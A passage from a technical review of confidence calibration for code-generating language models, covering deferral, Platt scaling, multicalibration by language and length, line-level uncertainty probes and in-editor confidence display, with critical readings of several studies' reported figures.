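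*Beyond Confidence* tested deferral on seven models that classify code, using vulnerability detection and defect prediction. It measured each model's accuracy on the predictions it did not defer, averaged over all deferral rates. For CodeBERT, a small code model, isotonic regression cut the ECE of an entropy-based score from 0.129 to 0.022 on vulnerability detection, but this average accuracy stayed near 0.754.

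On defect prediction, the best-calibrated score, mutual information, was close to useless for choosing what to defer. Isotonic regression gave it nearly perfect calibration, with an ECE between 0.001 and 0.010, but its deferral results were 0.772 to 0.843, while better scores reached 0.915 to 0.928. Deferring at random would have done about as well as mutual information, since it leaves accuracy unchanged on average and the models' overall accuracy was 76% to 85%.

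Temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse in these tests. CodeBERT's expected calibration error (ECE) on vulnerability detection rose from 0.146 to 0.203 after the researchers scaled the probability of the predicted label. They divided that probability by the temperature, whereas the standard method divides its log-odds, so the result is weak evidence about how well the standard method works.

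Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, propose a correction designed for deferral. It resembles Platt scaling, but wrong programs count for more when fitting the curve, so the result leans towards caution. If each failure counts twice, a group of programs with a 66% pass rate gets a confidence of about 0.49. We would therefore expect worse calibration than from ordinary Platt scaling, but the preliminary results on MBPP+ show the opposite:

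| Model and measure | No correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Weighted Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, Brier score | 0.273 | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, ECE | 0.223 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| CodeLlama, Brier score | 0.220 | 0.248 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
| CodeLlama, ECE | 0.108 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.045 |

These numbers are hard to accept. At the pass rates reported for the two models elsewhere, 66% and 46%, the weighted method's Brier scores imply skill of about 0.28 and 0.31, which would require an AUROC above 0.8 by the bell-curve estimate. The best of the 17 scores that the same researchers tested on MBPP+ had an AUROC of 0.70 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.60 for CodeLlama, and changing the weights in the fit can't improve how a score ranks the programs.

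The paper also reports over 70% accuracy when the tool answers 80% of the tasks. CodeLlama can't reach this if it passes 46% of all tasks, because 70% accuracy on 80% of the tasks would mean passing 56%. DeepSeek-Coder could, but an accuracy just over 70% would be a modest gain on the 66% it gets by answering every task.

The more original part of the proposal is what the tool does after a deferral. If the request is vague, the tool adds detail or drafts a plan before trying again. If the model lacks knowledge of a library, the tool supplies documentation and checks the new code with a compiler. If the task is too hard, the tool splits it into smaller ones and stops only if confidence stays low. Some of these steps bring in new evidence about the program, which rescaling cannot do. Rathnasuriya and Yang have not yet reported how many deferred tasks these steps would solve.

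## Does it help to calibrate by group, project or part of a program?

Suppose a model gives every program a confidence of 0.6. Half of the programs are in Python, where 80% pass, and half are in Rust, where 40% pass. The overall pass rate is 60%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the model's confidence is 0.2 too low for Python and 0.2 too high for Rust. Platt scaling can't fix this, because it gives every program with a raw confidence of 0.6 the same corrected value.

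A score is multicalibrated if confidence matches the pass rate at every confidence level within each of a chosen set of groups. The groups can overlap, so one program may count as Python, short and simple. The usual measure of error for a group is

group error = sum over confidence levels of (share of the group at that level) × (pass rate − confidence)²

In the example, it is 0.2², or 0.04, for each language. In practice, a score counts as multicalibrated if every group's error, multiplied by the group's share of all programs, is below a chosen tolerance. This allows larger errors for small groups, because their pass rates are harder to measure.

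### Correcting one group at a time

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe the basic algorithm, called iterative grouped histogram binning (IGHB):

1. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, multiply its share of all programs by the squared gap between pass rate and confidence.
2. Find the combination with the largest result, and change the confidence of its programs to their pass rate.
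3. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the amount calculated in the first step. To see how overlapping groups work, suppose the programs also differ in length, with equal numbers of each kind and these pass rates:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 90% | 70% |
| Rust | 50% | 30% |

The groups are Python, Rust, short and long. At first every program has a confidence of 0.6, so each language scores 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 and each length scores 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The algorithm therefore starts with the languages, raising Python to 0.8 and lowering Rust to 0.4. Short programs now have a confidence of either 0.8 or 0.4, and those at 0.8 are all in Python, so the algorithm can raise them to 0.9. With a small enough tolerance, it continues until the confidence for each of the four combinations of language and length matches that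 combination's pass rate, although "short Python programs" was not one of the groups.

The two language corrections lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20, and the length corrections lower it to 0.19. The language corrections also raise AUROC from 0.5 to 0.71, because Python programs now rank above Rust ones, but they leave it at 0.5 among programs in the same language.

The corrections depend on how accurately the pass rates are measured. With 50 labelled programs of each kind, a pass rate can have a standard error of 0.07, so a correction of 0.1 may be partly noise. A variant called iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB) reduces this problem by correcting larger sets, such as all Python programs with a confidence of at least 0.7. It fits a simple curve to each set, much like Platt scaling, and stops when the Brier score on separate validation programs no longer improves.

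### Results on generated code

*Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested these methods on three open reasoning models. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 5,714 problems from LiveCodeBench (all Python), MultiPL-E (HumanEval translated into other languages) and McEval (40 languages). The raw confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output, including the model's reasoning.

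Campos and colleagues grouped programs by language, by length and by complexity. They measured complexity by the code's structure or, where available, the benchmark's difficulty label. They also tried a simpler method that adds a fixed amount to the raw confidence for each group a program belongs to. These offsets make a group's average confidence match its pass rate but don't guarantee a match at each confidence level.

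These are the skill scores:

| Benchmark and model | No correction | Platt scaling | Group offsets | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.86 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | −0.75 | 0.15 |
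| McEval, Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| McEval, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

IGLB beat Platt scaling in every row, with an average skill score of 0.35 compared with 0.15. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 0.37 over ordinary calibration, but the average gain over Platt scaling in its results is 0.20. The simple group offsets did just as well as IGLB, averaging 0.36, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing a program's groups. But IGLB had the lowest group error for most of the groups that Campos and colleagues checked.

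IGHB did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight rows. Campos and colleagues note that it tends to overfit, but its tolerance may be a bigger problem. They set the tolerance to one divided by the number of bins, or 0.05 for their 20 bins. In the opening example, each language's error multiplied by its share is 0.02, which is below that tolerance, so IGHB would stop without correcting anything. Stopping early would explain why GPT-OSS's skill score on MultiPL-E rose only from −2.07 to −1.86.

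The highest skill score, 0.76 for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably has little to do with judging code. GPT-OSS failed mainly by producing no executable code, and 91% of the programs it did produce passed. The length groups are based on the length of the extracted code, so they could indicate when a program was missing. If GPT-OSS's overall pass rate was about 51%, as the paper's accuracy figures suggest, just checking whether there was any code would have given a skill score of about 0.81. Without this row, IGLB's average gain over Platt scaling falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

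The paper also reports large gains in how accurately confidence predicts whether a program passes, counting confidence of at least 0.5 as a prediction that it will. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill on McEval, group offsets raised this accuracy from 29% to 87%. However, the accuracy was probably 29% at first because the model was confident in nearly all its programs and about 71% of them failed. Always predicting failure would then be right 71% of the time, and group offsets improve on that by about 16 points.

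#### Which groups helped

On McEval, grouping by language helped most and grouping by complexity helped least. Combining complexity and length did worse than combining either one with language, probably because long programs also tend to be complex. Grouping by all three gave the best results.

How much calibration helps can depend on the programming language. On McEval's Rust programs, Qwen3-Coder's confidence typically differed from its pass rate by about 75 percentage points (a group error of 0.56). Platt scaling reduced the gap to 50 points and IGLB to 19. In Python, the gap was 25 points before correction, 23 after Platt scaling and 16 after IGLB. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, so some of the remaining gap may be noise in the measured pass rates.

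Grouping by programming language is easy because the language of a generated program is always known. Grouping by the difficulty labels used in programming competitions is less practical because developers' own requests don't have them. None of these groupings can help choose between two programs that belong to all the same groups.

Adding groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, with this kind of algorithm, extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups hide. In their example, Qwen3-8B answered computer security questions. After calibration by topic, its answers with 70% to 80% confidence looked well calibrated, averaging 76% confidence and 75% accuracy. But only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest.

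Fedorova and colleagues found that adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with topic groups alone. They didn't test code, but the method would be easy to try there. For example, among programs of the same language and length, a model might be less reliable on those where its reasoning switched between two algorithms.

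### Confidence in a code revision

When a model revises existing code, it copies most of it unchanged. The mean token probability can therefore be close to 1 even if the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens in its only change, but the minimum token probability will still be low.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* compares the minimum token probability with scores for the whole revision. Two other scores average the probabilities of the least probable tokens, and one of them gives extra weight to tokens that later parts of the revision depend on. The paper uses 14 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models fixed 777 bugs and 1,041 security vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, and made changes requested in 900 code review comments.

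The minimum token probability did best on bug repair. After Platt scaling, its average skill score for predicting an exact match with the human fix was about 0.19, calculated from the Brier scores and success rates. The skill score for the mean token probability never exceeded about 0.05, and for five models Platt scaling gave almost every revision the same confidence.

For code review comments, the whole-revision scores ranked exact matches slightly better than the minimum did. According to the paper, this is because a reviewer's request often has several good answers, so a low token probability doesn't necessarily mean a mistake.

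#### What counted as correct

None of these revisions had to pass tests. One label was exact match, and another was "edit progress", which compares the original and revised code with the human fix:

edit progress = (distance from original to human fix − distance from revision to human fix) / distance from original to human fix

A revision counted as correct if its edit progress was above zero. For example, if the original was ten edits from the human fix and the revision was eight edits from it, edit progress is 0.2 and the revision counts as correct, though it may still contain the bug. A working fix written differently could be further from the human version and count as wrong.

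For vulnerabilities, the study also checked whether a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, stopped reporting the problem and raised no new alarms. The success rate varied widely with the choice of label. Of Qwen2.5-72B's vulnerability fixes, 3.7% matched the human fix exactly, 16.0% made edit progress and 70.2% passed the checks. A confidence score calibrated for edit progress would underestimate the chance of passing the checks by more than 50 percentage points.

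The least confident token also barely predicted those checks. Its implied skill score after Platt scaling was between about −0.05 and 0.05 for the 12 models where scaling didn't put every prediction in a single bin. Static checks aren't tests either, but they depend less than the other two labels on matching someone else's text. As with exact match on single lines, a token-based score can predict similarity to human code much better than it predicts whether the code is sound.

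#### Finding groups automatically

The study's other proposal, local Platt scaling, forms the groups automatically. It turns each request and revision into an embedding, combines the embedding with the raw confidence, and clusters similar cases. It then fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster. For a case that fits no cluster, it uses either the general curve or the raw confidence.

Local scaling generally improved calibration over a single curve, especially for code review comments, where the single curve left more error to remove. With a single curve, Llama-3.1-8B's minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.16 for exact matches on review comments, compared with 0.05 on bug repair. The researchers fitted the review curve on comments from a different dataset, which may explain part of the error.

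They also searched up to 60 combinations of settings for local scaling and reported the best results. If they chose the settings using the test cases, those results overstate the benefit. A developer may also be unable to tell what the programs in a cluster have in common, whereas "this model does badly in Rust" is easy to understand.

### Estimating which lines need editing

A single confidence score for a long program doesn't show a reviewer which parts are most likely to be wrong. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to give each line and token its own probability of being correct.

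To get programs with labelled mistakes, Gros and Devanbu used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to attempt 1,775 problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, a benchmark of functions from popular GitHub projects. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest repair that passed. If no repair passed, they compared the program with a reference solution, if one was available. They labelled every changed token as wrong, along with every line that contained a changed token. If a program passed its tests without repair, they labelled all its lines as correct.

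GPT-4o wrote a program that shifts the digits of a number in a circle and should reverse them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. The only wrong token was a `>=` that should have been `>`. Repairs to programs for harder problems were much less confined to one place. On LiveCodeBench, the model-written repairs changed an average of 46% of the tokens in GPT-4o's programs.

The labels are based on which lines the repair changed, but a developer could often fix the same bug by editing different lines. Gros and Devanbu also had to discard failed programs that had neither a repair nor a reference solution. This removed 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failures and raised its pass rate in the data from 46% to 60%, so confidence calibrated on these programs would probably be too high on the full set of problems.

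#### Five ways to score a line

The simplest score for a line was the lowest probability of any token in it. Another score was based on agreement. The model wrote five more programs, and a token kept in three of them got a confidence of 0.6. The line's agreement score was the average confidence of its tokens. The model could also state a confidence for each line of its finished program.

The other two scores came from probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These models process GPT-4o's code, so the probes don't need access to GPT-4o's own hidden states.

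These are the results for lines written by GPT-4o:

| Score | ECE | Skill | Skill after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.29 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Agreement with five samples | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Probe, 7 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

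The probes did even better on Qwen2.5-Coder's lines, with skill scores of 0.31 and 0.33 after Platt scaling. Gros and Devanbu suggest that this model makes more frequent and perhaps more obvious mistakes.

However, these figures pool lines from different programs, so a score can do well without finding the faulty line. Based on the paper's token counts, a score that depended only on whether each program passed would have an AUROC of roughly 0.75 for GPT-4o's tokens, about the same as the probes' 0.74 and 0.76. The probes don't perfectly predict which programs pass, so some of their AUROC may come from locating faults. Measuring that would require comparing lines within the same failing program.

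The probes also did much worse on a benchmark they weren't trained on. For GPT-4o's functions on RepoCod, the smaller probe had an AUROC of 0.66 and a skill score of 0.08, even after Platt scaling on RepoCod. Agreement between samples did best there, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a skill score of 0.19. Stated confidence had a skill score of only 0.03.

The order was different on the simpler benchmarks. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for lines on HumanEval+, although this is based on only 24 failing programs. RepoCod is closer to most developers' work. Agreement needs no training beyond fitting a Platt curve, but it requires generating five more programs.

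### Showing confidence in an editor

In an experiment that predates these line-level probabilities, Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted doubtful code for programmers, using token-level labels derived from patches that people had written. According to Gros and Devanbu, the experiment suggested that developers benefit when highlights correctly mark code that is likely to need repair. That leaves open how much an unreliable score would help, since a misplaced highlight could draw attention away from the real fault.

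In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, presented at the FSE software engineering conference in 2026, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues studied calibration with data from real code editors. Researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, and Delft University of Technology led the study. The data covers more than 24 million interactions in several programming languages, far more than any of the benchmarks.

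One study compared models' confidence with whether developers accepted their suggestions. Fitting a single Platt scaling curve for all users didn't consistently make the confidence scores more useful. Fitting a curve for each user could help, but only with enough data about that user.

A general curve might fail because developers accept suggestions at different rates, as in the opening example. If one developer accepts 80% of suggestions and another accepts 40%, a shared confidence of 0.6 is wrong for both. But the first developer may be less careful, or may ask for easier code. A curve fitted to each developer would match their acceptance rate in either case, so it could assign high confidence to code that doesn't work if the developer is careless. Test results would avoid this problem, but most suggestions in an editor are fragments that no test has run yet.

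New users have no history to fit a curve to, but a tool could start with the general curve and gradually move to a personal one. A tool could also calibrate by project, which would let it use data from several developers and get some of the labels from the project's tests.

Koohestani and colleagues also worked with expert designers and 153 professional developers on how to display confidence. The developers preferred colours to numbers, and wanted the colours in the editor as a normal part of generating code. These preferences don't show that colours helped them catch more bugs.

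Colours still depend on calibration, because someone has to choose the confidence threshold for green. A tool could make code green only where skipping a review is worth the risk, which was above a confidence of 0.875 in the first section's example. If the confidence was calibrated only on average, as in the opening example, green code could be much more likely to be wrong in Rust than in Python, and a developer who saw only the colour would have no number to question.
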